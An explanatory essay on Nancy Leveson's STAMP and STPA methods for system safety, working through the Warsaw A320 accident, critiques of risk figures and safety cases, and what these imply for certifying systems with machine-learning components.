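# Nancy Leveson on the safety of AI and machine learning systems

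## How STAMP and STPA work

Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics and astronautics at MIT, studies why complex systems, especially those that depend on software, have accidents and how engineers can prevent them. She came to the subject from computer science. According to the biography on MIT's *Nancy Leveson* page, she previously held a chair in that field at the University of Washington, and her first book, *Safeware* (1995), was about computers and system safety. Much of her work draws on accidents. Online Ethics, a teaching archive, carries her investigation of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses. According to USENIX, the computing association, she was also an expert consultant to the inquiries into the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, the Deepwater Horizon blowout and the Texas City refinery explosion. In 2004 she published the paper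 that introduced STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), her model of why accidents happen, and she explained it at length in the book *Engineering a Safer World* (2012). She and her MIT colleague John Thomas then wrote the *STPA Handbook* (2018), a free manual for engineers who want to use STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), her method of finding hazards, which is based on STAMP. Her textbook *An Introduction to System Safety Engineering* followed in 2023.

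Nearly all of this work concerns software that people wrote as explicit rules, and the pilots, operators and managers around it. Machine learning appears late and only briefly. Leveson wrote in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026) that AI in process control will worsen the difficulties operators already have in supervising automation, but she did not elaborate. Her lecture slides, *A Powerful New Approach to Safety Engineering*, list machine learning among the technologies to which researchers are extending STPA. Anyone who wants to know what her approach implies for AI has to start from the general theory.

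### Safety as a control problem

Safety engineers have traditionally described an accident as a chain of failures, such as moisture corroding a tank until the metal weakens and the tank bursts. Leveson treats such chains as one kind of accident among several. In STAMP, losses result from inadequate control of the system's behaviour. A loss is any outcome that the people responsible for the system want to prevent, such as death, damage or a failed mission. Safety is an emergent property, which means it arises from how the parts interact and doesn't belong to any part alone, so a reliable part isn't necessarily a safe one. To keep a system safe, someone or something has to enforce safety constraints, which are the limits its behaviour must stay within to avoid danger. For example, two aircraft must stay a minimum distance apart, and the pressure in a reactor must stay below a given value.

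"Control" here has its usual engineering meaning of a feedback loop. A controller, which may be a person or a program, sends commands, or control actions, to a process and receives feedback about it. The controller has a control algorithm, which selects the next command, and a process model, which is what the controller takes to be the current state of the process. The process model may be a few variables in software, and in a person it is usually called a mental model. Suppose a gauge shows rising pressure in a reactor. The operator's mental model changes to "pressure too high", and the operator follows training or a written procedure and opens a relief valve.

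Any part of a loop like this can fail. The sensor may break, the valve may stick, or the procedure may be wrong. Leveson gives particular attention to the process model, because a controller with a sound algorithm can still issue a dangerous command if its model is false. The model can become false when feedback is wrong, late or missing, or when the controller misreads correct feedback. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Introduction*, borrows terms from the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby to say that a controller needs a goal, a means of affecting the system, a means of observing it, and a model of it.

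Most systems contain many control loops, arranged in a hierarchy. In an airliner, the flight software commands the control surfaces, the crew command the software, and air traffic controllers instruct the crew. Airlines set procedures for crews. A regulator oversees the airlines and manufacturers and decides on certification, the formal judgement that an aircraft is acceptably safe to operate. Leveson calls this hierarchy the control structure. In a diagram of it, controllers with more authority appear higher, commands run down and feedback runs up. An arrow means only that a channel exists, and Leveson and Thomas warn analysts not to assume that commands are always obeyed. Pilots, for example, can refuse an instruction from the ground, sometimes rightly.

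Leveson's analysis of the 2014 explosion at the Shell chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands, shows most clearly how far up the explanation of an accident can go. Operators were restarting a reactor after maintenance and warming it with ethylbenzene, which reacted with the catalyst and produced gas. An automatic protection system closed an outlet to keep liquid out of the flare, as its designers intended, but this also trapped the gas. One level up, the operators had no training in start-up and no display of how fast the temperature was rising. They thought the reactor was starting too slowly, so they added heat. Higher still, nobody had repeated the tests that once showed the catalyst to be inert, although its composition had changed over the years. At the top, Dutch inspectors mostly checked that the company had the right procedures on paper. The account is less certain at its upper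 levels. Leveson concedes that some of the reasons for the management failings are surmise, because the original investigators did not ask the people involved about them.

### The four steps of STPA

STAMP is a theory of what causes accidents. STPA turns it into a procedure that engineers can apply to an unfinished design, and now has its own standard, SAE J3307. A related method, CAST, applies the theory to accidents that have already happened. Leveson and Thomas divide STPA into four steps.

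Analysts first define the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. A hazard is a system state that leads to a loss under worst-case surrounding conditions, and it must be something the designers can control. At a nuclear power station, the release of radioactive material is a hazard, while the wind that carries it towards a city is part of the surroundings. Brake failure is a possible cause of a hazard, not a hazard itself, and analysts who start from it tend to overlook other causes. The analysts then turn each hazard into a safety constraint by requiring the system to prevent it.

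Analysts next draw the control structure. They begin coarsely, with the whole flight crew as one box, and add detail later. For each controller, they list its responsibilities, then the information it needs to carry them out, then the feedback that could supply that information. Drawing the structure is sometimes enough to reveal a flaw, such as two controllers that can give conflicting commands with no way to resolve the conflict. The authors recommend starting before the design is finished.

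In the third step the analysts take each command in the diagram and ask how it could do harm. An unsafe control action is a command that leads to a hazard by being given, withheld, mistimed, or applied for too long or too short a time. The handbook's running example is an automatic brake controller on an airliner:

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| The controller does not give a command that safety requires | No braking during the landing roll, although the crew armed the system |
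| The controller gives a command that is unsafe | Braking during a normal takeoff |
| The command comes too early, too late or out of order | Braking starts too long after touchdown |
| The command stops too soon or lasts too long | Braking stops before the aircraft has slowed to taxi speed |

Each entry needs a context, because whether a command such as "brake" is safe depends on the situation. Leveson and Thomas call the four types provably complete. That may well be true of the forms a bad command can take, but it does not cover the contexts, which analysts still have to think of themselves.

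In the last step, analysts identify loss scenarios, which explain why an unsafe control action might occur or why a safe one might not be carried out. An unsafe action may occur because the controller breaks down, follows a flawed algorithm, receives a bad instruction from another controller, or has a false process model. A safe action may not be carried out because the command gets lost or the brakes respond too slowly. A scenario that ends with "the controller did not receive the touchdown signal" is incomplete until it explains why the signal was not received. Each finished scenario can then lead to a design change, a requirement or a test case. STPA is a worst-case method that assigns no probabilities, and analysts do not remove an entry from the list just because a backup system exists.

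### The Warsaw landing

On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 with 70 people on board landed at Warsaw in heavy rain, ran off the end of the runway and hit an embankment. Leveson uses the accident in both the handbook and her slides. Thrust reversers redirect engine thrust forwards to slow an aircraft on the ground. Deploying them in the air is dangerous, so the A320's software blocks them until its sensors indicate a landing. In Leveson's brief account, hydroplaning and other factors caused the software to treat the aircraft as airborne, so the pilots could not activate the reversers. She asks what failed, given that the software did what its designers had specified. O'Reilly's *12.2 Safety requirements*, an extract from a software engineering textbook, likewise concludes that the program contained no errors but its specification had left out a rare situation.

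The official account, the Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994), is longer and differs in places. Other aircraft had reported windshear, a sudden change of wind, so the crew flew the approach about 20 knots fast. They also banked to the right against a crosswind. The right wheels touched down 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway. The reversers could deploy only once the aircraft's weight had compressed the shock absorbers on both main landing gears, and the left one did not compress until nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. The pilots had moved the reverser levers to full about five seconds before that. The reversers then deployed, but too late, and the aircraft left the runway at 72 knots. One of the pilots and a passenger died.

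**Losses and hazards.** The losses are deaths and a destroyed aircraft. Leveson names the hazard as inadequate deceleration after landing, and the matching constraint is that the aircraft must slow at a sufficient rate within a set time of touchdown. A second constraint is that reversers must never deploy in flight. The software enforced the second constraint so strictly that it interfered with the first.

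Leveson draws the control structure as three boxes, with the pilot above the software and the software above the aircraft. The pilot's command reaches the reversers only through the software, which the crew could not override. The Main Commission recommended that Airbus study an emergency override, which would add an arrow to the diagram from the crew straight to the reversers. The commission's findings would also add boxes that Leveson leaves out. Lufthansa's manual allowed the extra 20 knots but gave crews no way to work out how much more runway they would need. The control tower, working from delayed weather data, reported a moderate wind from ahead and to the right, but the aircraft had a tailwind of about 18 knots at touchdown, against a limit of 10. The cockpit instruments displayed that tailwind, and the crew did not act on it.

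**Unsafe control actions.** In Leveson's account, the software withheld reverse thrust after the aircraft had landed, which is the first type in the table. By the commission's timings, it was the third type, a command that came too late. The difference matters when writing the requirement, because the events at Warsaw would have satisfied "the reversers must deploy after landing". The crew also performed an unsafe control action by continuing the landing when, in the commission's judgement, going around for another attempt was justified and still possible.

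**Loss scenarios.** The software's process model still had the aircraft in the air because the left shock absorber was not compressed. A fast, banked, very gentle touchdown had left the wings carrying much of the weight. The reversers' condition depended on the shock absorbers alone, so hydroplaning, which Leveson puts first, does not explain why they were blocked. Wheel speed mattered for the wheel brakes and, as an alternative trigger, for the spoilers, the panels on the wings that destroy lift. The pilots were also mistaken about the aircraft's state. Leveson's diagram gives their view as "plane has landed", but the Main Commission concluded that the bounce of the right landing gear had given them the false impression that both sides were down.

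The commission gave the crew's decisions as the cause and the design of the aircraft as a contributing influence. Leveson puts the design first. The figures are compatible with both views. The aircraft used about 410 metres of runway between the pilots' command and the unlocking of the reversers, and the commission calculated that it needed about 310 metres more than it had. Earlier braking would have started from a higher speed, so the aircraft might still not have stopped in time, but the delay was not trivial. Excess speed at touchdown also lengthened the ground roll by about 40 per cent.

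The example also does not test the method. The handbook's brake exercise contains a scenario very close to the Warsaw accident, in which a wet runway or a crosswind landing leaves the controller's process model at "in flight", but the handbook's authors knew about the accident when they wrote it. Trials would be needed to show whether analysts without that knowledge find such scenarios.

A learned component, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written rules, can occupy several places in such a diagram. It can be a sensor, as when an image classifier reports pedestrians to a conventional driving program. Its mistakes then enter the program's process model as false feedback, much like the feedback from the uncompressed shock absorber. It can also be the controller, as Baidu's Apollo software is in Thomas's diagram of a self-driving car, which includes a separate monitor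 and safety drivers who can steer, brake or press an emergency stop. Investigators at Warsaw could state the exact condition that blocked the reversers, but when training has produced both the control algorithm and the process model, there may be no such written condition to find. Or the component can advise a person who gives the command, in which case its errors can cause harm by distorting that person's mental model.

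## Why Leveson says a component cannot be judged safe on its own

A company that trains a pedestrian detector can measure how often it misses people. In Leveson's view, that figure cannot settle whether the detector is safe, because the answer also depends on the car's speed, on what the rest of the car does after a miss, and on whether a driver is watching the road. Her argument has three premises and a conclusion:

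1. Safety is an emergent property of a whole system in its surroundings.
2. Studying the parts separately reveals such a property only if they are largely independent and interact in simple ways.
3. Systems that rely heavily on software rarely meet those conditions.
4. Engineers therefore have to analyse the whole system and enforce safety constraints on it, including on the interactions between its parts.

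The second premise concerns what Leveson (2026), in *Safety-III*, calls analytic decomposition, which means taking a system apart, studying each piece and combining the results. According to her May 2024 slides, this practice assumes that each part operates independently and behaves the same way alone as it does in the system, that there are no feedback loops or non-linear effects, and that analysts can study interactions two at a time. Analysts can avoid these assumptions by using statistics when a system has many interchangeable parts that behave randomly, like the molecules of a gas. Neither approach suits airliners or hospitals, because their parts are too interdependent to study separately and too organised to average.

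The first premise supports the conclusion more strongly than it seems to. If safety means the absence of losses, and losses happen to particular people in particular places, then no component is safe by itself, however simple the system. The other two premises are about method and hold to varying degrees. Engineers can reduce the dependence between parts, for example by giving an emergency brake its own sensor and power supply. The better they do this, the more they can learn from testing each part alone.

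Leveson's slides illustrate the argument with a case from the Navy. Several aircraft were ferrying missiles, and one pilot carried out a planned test by aiming at the aircraft in front and trying to fire a dummy missile. Nobody knew that the software would substitute a different missile if the chosen one was badly positioned. An antenna stood between the dummy and the target, so the software fired a live missile instead, even though nothing had broken. The substitution rule probably made sense for combat, and a test of the software alone would have confirmed that it worked. It became dangerous when there was a live missile on board and a friendly aircraft ahead. Leveson tells the story in a few lines and gives no date or reference, so it is more useful as an illustration than as evidence.

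Leveson's undated slides, *A True Sociotechnical Approach to Safety in Complex Systems*, describe a second case, a Tu-204 airliner that landed in Moscow in 2012. Because the touchdown was soft and there was a crosswind, the switches that sense weight on the wheels did not activate and the thrust reversers stayed locked, much as they had at Warsaw. The pilots assumed the reversers were deploying as usual and applied high engine power to stop sooner. This drove the aircraft forwards, and it eventually hit a highway embankment. At Warsaw a similar interlock had only delayed the braking. An analysis of the interlock alone would not have revealed this difference, which came from what the crew did next.

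### Reliable but unsafe

Engineers call a part reliable if it consistently does what its designers specified. Leveson draws failures and unsafe scenarios as two overlapping circles: some failures are harmless, some are dangerous, and some dangerous scenarios involve no failure. Her example in *Safety-III* is a gun, which is both reliable and safe to use if someone fires it in an empty desert, pointing it away from themselves. In a crowded shopping mall, the gun is just as reliable but is not safe to fire.

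Leveson writes, "Safety depends on context, while reliability does not." The second half is too strong, since engineers normally define reliability for stated operating conditions, and a gun that jams in sand is less reliable in a desert. But those conditions cover only what affects whether the gun fires, while its safety also depends on who is standing in front of it. Safety and reliability can also conflict. The Navy's substitution rule made a successful launch more likely, and this caused the problem during a test.

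The nearest counterpart to reliability for a learned component is accuracy on test examples. Developers can raise that accuracy without fixing a dangerous interaction. They may even create one if drivers pay less attention as the detector improves.

### Her objections to risk figures

In probabilistic risk assessment, analysts estimate how often each part of a system will fail and combine the estimates into a figure for the whole. In her 2024 slides, Leveson objects that the method requires failures to be independent and leaves out accidents in which nothing fails. She also says it does not work for software, new designs or human error in complex systems. Two scientific evaluations, one from the 1980s and one from 2002, found that its results varied by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. She adds that for every accident she has seen, a risk assessment had shown that it could not happen.

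That last point is weaker than it sounds because Leveson studies accidents, so she sees the assessments that turned out badly and not those for systems that ran for decades without trouble. The spread in the results is a stronger objection, because an estimate that could be wrong by a factor of 1,000 cannot show that a system meets a strict target. *Safety-III* says only that the accuracy of such numbers is controversial.

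An example with invented figures shows how the independence assumption can mislead. Suppose a pedestrian detector misses 1 person in 1,000. Engineers add a second sensor, which in clear-weather tests catches 90 per cent of the people the first one misses. Multiplying 1/1,000 by 1/10 gives a combined miss rate of 1 in 10,000, or 100 people in every million. But suppose also that 500 of every million encounters happen in dense fog, which blinds both sensors:

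| Conditions | Encounters | First sensor misses | Both sensors miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 999,500 | 500 | 50 |
| Dense fog | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 550 |

The first sensor still misses 1 in 1,000 people overall, but the pair misses 550 in a million, five and a half times the estimate. The second sensor misses 55 per cent of the people the first one misses, not 10 per cent. Probabilistic methods can account for such common causes, so a risk analyst can correct the estimate, but only after somebody thinks of fog. An STPA team would ask why both sensors might fail to report a person, and could require the car to slow down or stop when it cannot see far enough ahead. That constraint is worth having however rare fog is. Whether to pay for a third sensor does depend on how rare fog is, so probability estimates are still of some use even if most of Leveson's criticisms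 are right.

### What Leveson has said about AI

Leveson's few known remarks that mention AI by name are recent. The slides that mention extending STPA to machine learning date from May 2024. They list it under "New Research", beside items such as human-automation teaming and new approaches to risk assurance, so she was presenting it as unfinished work. Her warning about AI in process control came in 2026.

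The conferences on her methods add little. MIT's *2024 STAMP Workshop Program (Virtual)* (2024) and *2025 STAMP Workshop Program / Schedule* (2025) both list her and Thomas as opening the workshop. The 2025 program lists no other talk by her, and its presentations on AI are by researchers elsewhere. The 2024 book of abstracts from EuroSTAMP, the European conference, includes work on machine learning by other people but no keynote abstract. MIT's publication list for her group has no entry under her name from September 2023 to January 2026 that mentions AI or machine learning in its title or description. The closest is a January 2025 paper, written with five colleagues, on drones that use a vision system to identify visual markers when they take off and land.

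*Safety-III*, from January 2026, discusses automation in general. Leveson writes that designers keep people in systems to handle situations in which nobody can define the safe action in advance. She also says that any automated controller expected to respond to a hazardous state needs information that the state exists. Both remarks seem to apply to learned controllers, but that is an inference, as is much of what people present as Leveson's view of AI.

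### Dobbe's application of her lessons

In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Roel Dobbe, a researcher at Delft University of Technology, makes such inferences openly. He takes seven lessons from Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* and gives his own account of what each would mean for AI.

The first lesson is that "high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety". Dobbe applies it to predictive policing, in which a model forecasts criminal activity. Developers may adjust the model until its outputs pass a statistical test of fairness. Police officers then use their discretion in acting on the forecasts and make more arrests in neighbourhoods they already patrol heavily. Those arrests become training data for the next version of the model. A test of the model's outputs can miss this bias because it builds up through a feedback loop, which analytic decomposition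 assumes is absent. Dobbe would draw the system's boundary widely enough to include the source of the data and how the police use the forecasts.

Dobbe also discusses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities used a risk classification system to help select cases and wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. He argues that a proper model of the process would have included how a false accusation affects a family's finances and health, and that this would have led to safeguards such as a real chance to contest the verdict. With a more accurate classifier, the authorities would have accused fewer innocent families, but those still wrongly accused would have been no better off.

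Materials limit what a mechanical engineer can build, but software has no such limits, so designers can keep adding functions until nobody fully understands the result. Leveson calls this the curse of flexibility. In a passage from her 2012 book that Dobbe quotes, she traces nearly all the serious software-related accidents of the previous twenty years to flawed requirements, not coding errors. Removing bugs does little to prevent such accidents, because a program can carry out a flawed requirement perfectly.

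Dobbe thinks the curse of flexibility is severe in large language models. He concludes that they are "unsafe by design" because they are complex and flexible, and developers struggle to impose reasonable safety requirements on them. This goes further than Leveson's argument allows, since her reasoning implies that nobody can judge a component safe or unsafe apart from its use. A language model that suggests captions for holiday photographs poses different hazards from one that recommends drug doses. The curse of flexibility supports the narrower claim that developers cannot write adequate safety requirements for a model until someone decides what it is for. Dobbe says it would be naive to expect system safety methods to transfer easily to AI, but he suggests that they could help people work out when not to use AI at all.

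### Why component accuracy still matters

Leveson's *Safety-III* presents systems theory as an addition to older methods and says that engineers still need to understand individual components. One of Dobbe's cases shows why. In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot hit a truck that was crossing a Florida highway, and the Tesla's driver died. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's automation was not designed to identify a crossing truck, and that its design let the driver stop paying attention for long periods. Dobbe says Tesla could either make the vision system detect such trucks or restrict it to situations where its errors cannot create a hazard. The first remedy would improve the component itself. Where nothing else in a system can catch a component's errors, the component's accuracy largely determines how often they do harm.

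*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes component testing as necessary but insufficient. (AUC, or area under the curve, is a common score for classifiers.) This is consistent with Leveson's lesson that high reliability is not necessary if the purpose of testing is to find out how a part behaves. Designers can build a safe system around a part that often fails, but only if they know how it fails.

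The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that extra controls, such as safeguards around a weak part, make a system more complex and can therefore cause new accidents. Leveson answers that controls help when engineers derive them from an explicit model of the system and keep checking them against it, and Kroll and colleagues agree. Such a model is harder to write when the system includes a learned component.

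### Behaviour specified by data

STPA normally produces written requirements that engineers can compare with a design, such as the rule for releasing the A320's thrust reversers. They can also write "detect every person within 60 metres" for a pedestrian detector, but nobody has written a rule that defines a person in terms of pixels, and developers use labelled images instead. Negri (2026), Amazon Robotics' head of robotics safety, said in *Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots*, a talk at that year's MIT workshop, that classical safety standards assume designers have fully specified a machine's behaviour in advance. Kroll and colleagues ask whether STAMP's tools must change for AI systems that developers specify "inductively", through examples, and they leave the question open.

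The gap may be narrower than this suggests. STPA starts with constraints on the car, such as not hitting people. Analysts can write those constraints, and trace a failure to brake back to a missed detection, without knowing how the detector works inside. But no one can later read the detector's rules to confirm that they meet the requirement. Tests on examples have to replace that check, so choosing the examples becomes a safety decision.

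The choice of what a model predicts can also be a requirement. Kroll and colleagues cite a US healthcare model that helped allocate care to high-risk patients. Its developers used the cost of each patient's care as a proxy for how ill the patient was. Black patients spent far less on care for equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. Even perfect cost predictions would not have solved this. The fault resembles those that Leveson finds in conventional software, where a program correctly carries out a flawed requirement. Here the flaw was in the choice of training target, which a reviewer of written requirements could easily overlook. Kroll and colleagues partly blame the wider problem on the belief that machine learning is an entirely new kind of software, which they say has led developers to abandon requirements engineering on a wide scale.

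Thomas Dietterich, an emeritus professor at Oregon State University, has proposed ways to bring machine learning back into that kind of discipline. *Integrating machine learning into safety-critical systems* (Dietterich, 2025) starts from the usual practice of gathering as much data as possible, often data collected for other purposes. Learning theory gives statistical guarantees only for inputs drawn from the same distribution as the training data. If the system mostly works in conditions that the data cover poorly, its errors can be arbitrarily large. Dietterich would have developers first define the operational design domain, the conditions in which the system has to work, then divide it into scenarios and deliberately collect data for each one. For example, a team that listed fog as a scenario would have to record pedestrians in fog.

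He also proposes a check on what the model does between its training examples. Take two neighbouring examples, x₁ and x₂, and let f be the function that the model has learned. For every mixture of the two, with α between 0 and 1, the check measures the gap

|f(αx₁ + (1 − α)x₂) − (αf(x₁) + (1 − α)f(x₂))|

and finds its largest value. Suppose a model outputs 60 per cent braking for an obstacle 10 metres away and 40 per cent for one at 20 metres. A straight line between them gives 50 per cent at 15 metres. If the model outputs 10 per cent there, the gap is 40 percentage points, and engineers have found something to investigate without needing a full specification of correct braking. Dietterich warns that the methods for computing this may not scale to large models. The check also tests smoothness, not correctness. If both examples carry the same wrong label, the model can pass easily, and with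 camera images a point halfway between two photographs may not correspond to any real scene.

These proposals still treat the model as a part that engineers can check separately. For hazards that nobody foresaw, Dietterich turns to Leveson's view of safety as control. The controller here includes the developers, operators and regulators who have to notice when conditions change, and he asks whether AI could help them. Anomaly detectors for images have improved greatly, but none can guarantee to catch everything new. Near misses can be harder to detect. If a pedestrian jumps out of the way, a car may register no problem because it kept the required two metres. To recognise the near miss, the software would have to work out what would have happened if the pedestrian had not moved. Dietterich (2025), in *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?*, adds that such monitoring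 should also detect departures from the operational design domain.

Dietterich's process still has engineers estimate the likelihood of each harm and design the system to a socially acceptable level of risk, a part of traditional practice that Leveson distrusts. He is less hopeful about general-purpose AI, which can cause a very wide range of harms and has no defined operational design domain outside narrow applications. Without one, developers have no fixed list of scenarios for which to collect data. The technology also changes often enough to alter the system's scope and potential harms, and he considers the companies and regulators responsible for controlling it poorly developed for the task.

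## Certifying systems that contain learned components

Only a few kinds of product need a government certificate, including aircraft, nuclear power plants and some medical devices. Leveson and Thomas note in *Certification of Safety-Critical Systems* (2023), a column in the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*, that companies that make other dangerous products answer mainly to the courts. In both cases, someone has to decide whether the evidence of safety is good enough, and a learned component makes that decision harder.

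### How certification usually works

The procedure is much the same across industries, according to *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by an expert committee of the US National Academies. Engineers look for hazards, estimate how likely and severe each one is, and choose safeguards. They write safety requirements, build the system to meet them, and test and analyse the result. Where the law requires a certificate, the company gives the regulator documents showing that it did all this. If it later changes the design or updates the software, it usually has to repeat some of the work.

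The engineers use risk estimates to decide when they can stop adding safeguards. They combine the chance of a failure with the severity of its result, and if the risk is too high, they add a backup part or a monitor and calculate again.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) generally takes part early in development, while the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the agency responsible for cars, more often gets involved near the end, when basic design changes are expensive.

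A certificate also covers only a stated use, and actual use can differ. The Sikorsky S-92A helicopter is not certified for landing on raised helidecks, yet it operates mainly in the offshore market, under FAA-authorised exemptions. In a 2025 case study on MIT's publication list, Clementino Veras Neto, Rodrigo Rose and John Thomas applied CAST to a hypothetical S-92A accident based closely on a real incident. They found unsafe decisions by the crew, the operator, the manufacturer and the FAA. A learned component used outside its stated use may face conditions that its data cover poorly.

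### What Leveson and Thomas reject

Leveson and Thomas argue that today's certification methods date from 40 to 60 years ago, when most dangerous machines were electromechanical and accidents usually began with a broken part. Engineers have since tried to fit software into the same methods.

Redundancy, for example, protects against pump failure because two pumps rarely wear out in the same hour. But two copies of a program share any design flaw, so the same situation will trigger it in both. Leveson and Thomas say redundancy is of limited use for software and proved much harder to apply there than in hardware.

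They also reject failure probabilities for software and for the people who supervise it, as Leveson does in her slides. In the case of people, they argue that the work has changed. Operators once read gauges and pressed buttons, and analysts could at least try to count their errors. Operators now monitor computers, which is a far more complicated mental task.

Software also links parts that the calculations treat as independent. Aviation guidance tells analysts who combine a failure with an operational event to make sure the two are independent. In *Limitations of Commercial Aviation Safety Assessment Standards*, a set of MIT slides, Rose (2024) asks whether this holds for MCAS, the software that pushed down the nose of the Boeing 737 MAX before two fatal crashes. If MCAS activates wrongly, it can take the aircraft out of its normal range of flight. An analyst who multiplied the probability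 of a false activation by the probability of leaving that range would underestimate how likely the two are to occur together.

Because nobody could supply a failure probability for software, several industries used levels of rigour instead, with names such as "design assurance level" and "safety integrity level". The more dangerous the function, the more carefully programmers must document, review and test the code. Leveson and Thomas object that this care does not fix flawed requirements. They make the same complaint about formal methods, which use mathematics to prove that a program matches its specification. They quote Tony Hoare, a pioneer of the field, who conceded in 1996 that the world did not suffer much from the problem his research was meant to solve.

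The column is a short opinion piece and gives no accident counts, so readers have to take its claim about flawed requirements largely on trust. Its argument about what each practice can detect is more persuasive.

### What they propose, and where AI comes in

Leveson and Thomas want engineers to work out the safety constraints on the whole system before designing it, and assign a share of them to each component. Experts from different fields should be able to read the specifications, so that a pilot or a doctor can spot a mistake that a programmer would miss. Designers should record their assumptions, because accidents tend to follow changes, and operators need early warning when an assumption stops being true. Leveson and Thomas offer STPA as one of the tools. They mostly pose questions about certification itself, including how regulators can assure safety without the probabilistic methods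 that the authors think no longer work.

The column does not mention machine learning, and it mentions AI only once, when the authors ask how anyone will assure that a component implemented by AI meets the safety requirements assigned to it. They do not answer the question, so applying the rest of their argument to learned components is an inference.

Most of Leveson's argument about conventional software also applies to learned components. Two neural networks trained on the same photographs are likely to miss some of the same unusual pedestrians, so a second network may add little protection. Formal proof is harder for learned components than for ordinary code because it requires a written specification, which they lack.

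The objection to probabilities applies less well to learned components. A conventional program may run correctly for years until a rare combination of inputs exposes a flaw, so engineers have few errors to count. An image classifier makes mistakes on a steady fraction of ordinary inputs, which anyone with enough labelled images can measure. That measurement is informative only for conditions like those in the sample. The National Academies committee found that, for components that must notice unfamiliar objects, validity depends on assumptions that nobody can check before deployment.

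### Arguing for safety after the design is finished

In many industries, a company seeking approval for a system writes a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a given use. The idea grew out of disasters such as the Windscale reactor fire of 1957 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. Many authors draw the argument in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a diagram format with boxes for claims and circles for evidence.

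Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, gives the example of an insulin pump. The top box of the diagram contains the claim that the pump is "adequately safe for routine use", and side notes define each of those terms. Below it are claims that the makers have dealt with the risks of low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection. Each claim is divided into smaller ones until every one can be supported with evidence.

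Leveson has criticised this practice since at least *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), and she continues the argument in her July 2020 white paper on the limitations of safety assurance and GSN. In *Nancy's White Papers*, she says that people put great effort into assuring a system's safety once its design is complete, and that the paper describes the difficulties and some alternatives. She gave a talk on the subject at MIT's workshop that month. According to Surfing Complexity's *All we can do is find problems* (2020), a blog post by someone who attended, she wrote on her last slide that hazard analysis can find problems but "cannot prove that no problems exist". Analysts should therefore explore a design rather than try to confirm that it is safe.

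Hawkins, who works at the University of York, a centre of safety case research, accepts much of the criticism. He lists three of Leveson's complaints: people who write safety cases look for evidence that favours a conclusion they have already reached, they start too late to influence the design, and they treat the safety case as paperwork. All three match criticisms in the official review of the loss of a British Nimrod military aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006. Charles Haddon-Cave, who wrote the review, called the aircraft's safety case "virtually worthless as a safety tool". He also concluded that a competent one would have saved the aircraft, which supports the use of safety cases if people do them properly.

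Hawkins proposes to fix these problems with a better procedure. After adding each layer of the argument, the developers look for reasons why it might be false and deal with those before going further. Independent reviewers then examine the case, and operators update it while the system is in use. This would answer the complaint about timing if companies followed it. It is harder to say whether it would reduce bias, because Hawkins illustrates the method with a simplified example and does not test it.

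Another limit of the insulin pump argument is that it covers only the hazards listed in the project's hazard log, so a hazard that nobody listed would be missing from the diagram in any notation. STPA could help fill the log, and Hirata and Nadjm-Tehrani use it with GSN in *Combining GSN and STPA for Safety Arguments*. Leveson objects to the order of the work and the state of mind behind it, but neither objection rules out writing the argument down.

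Leveson's position is that no hazard analysis, including a thorough STPA, can prove that a system is safe, but regulators must still decide whether to approve one. Schmid (2020) tries to help them in *Model-based certification of automated vehicles*, an MIT master's thesis that Leveson supervised. Schmid develops safety requirements and a conceptual architecture for an automated vehicle, then derives the organisation and procedures that a certifying body would need. In Leveson's scheme, engineers develop the conceptual architecture after the requirements and before the detailed physical and logical design, so a regulator could review it while changes are still cheap. Schmid's abstract mentions unsafe software behaviour but not machine learning, and approving an architecture would not establish whether a trained detector meets the requirements assigned to it.

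In 2025 SAE International, a standards body for the vehicle and aerospace industries, published J3307, the STPA standard. Regulators and customers can now cite it, which makes an STPA easier to require, but someone still has to judge whether the results justify a certificate.

### How much credit a learned component can earn

The main dispute is over how much credit, if any, evidence about a learned component can earn in certification. "Credit" is the extent to which the case for the whole system may rely on that component behaving well. The term comes from Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024, revised June 2025). The paper describes a spectrum from no credit, where other parts must keep the system safe whatever the learned component does, to full credit, based on careful training and testing.

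Bloomfield and Rushby argue for staying near the first end. They say testing alone cannot give very high confidence. If a component fails dangerously with probability p on each demand, the chance that it passes n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95 per cent confident that p is below a target, testers need enough successes in a row to bring that chance down to 0.05 when p equals the target, which takes about 3 divided by the target. A target of one failure in a million demands needs about 3 million tests without a failure. A target of one in a billion, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider typical of the most critical computer-controlled systems, needs about 3 billion, or about 95 years at one test per second. Retraining the component would weaken the earlier results as evidence, because it changes the component.

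For conventional systems, engineers fill the gap with a detailed understanding of how the design works. Bloomfield and Rushby think this is currently infeasible for learned components, because training produces behaviour that nobody can trace in enough detail. They would instead put simpler guards around the component, ideally ordinary software that engineers can analyse. Engineers have long done the same with bought-in software of uncertain quality.

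Suppose that the system fails only when the component makes a dangerous error and the guard misses it:

P(system fails) = P(component errs) × P(guard misses, given that the component errs)

With a target of one failure in a million demands, the credit given to the component determines how good the guard has to be:

| Credit | Error rate the regulator accepts for the component | Highest miss rate allowed for the guard |
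|---|---|---|
| None | Always wrong | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Partial | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Full | 1 in 1,000,000 | No guard needed |

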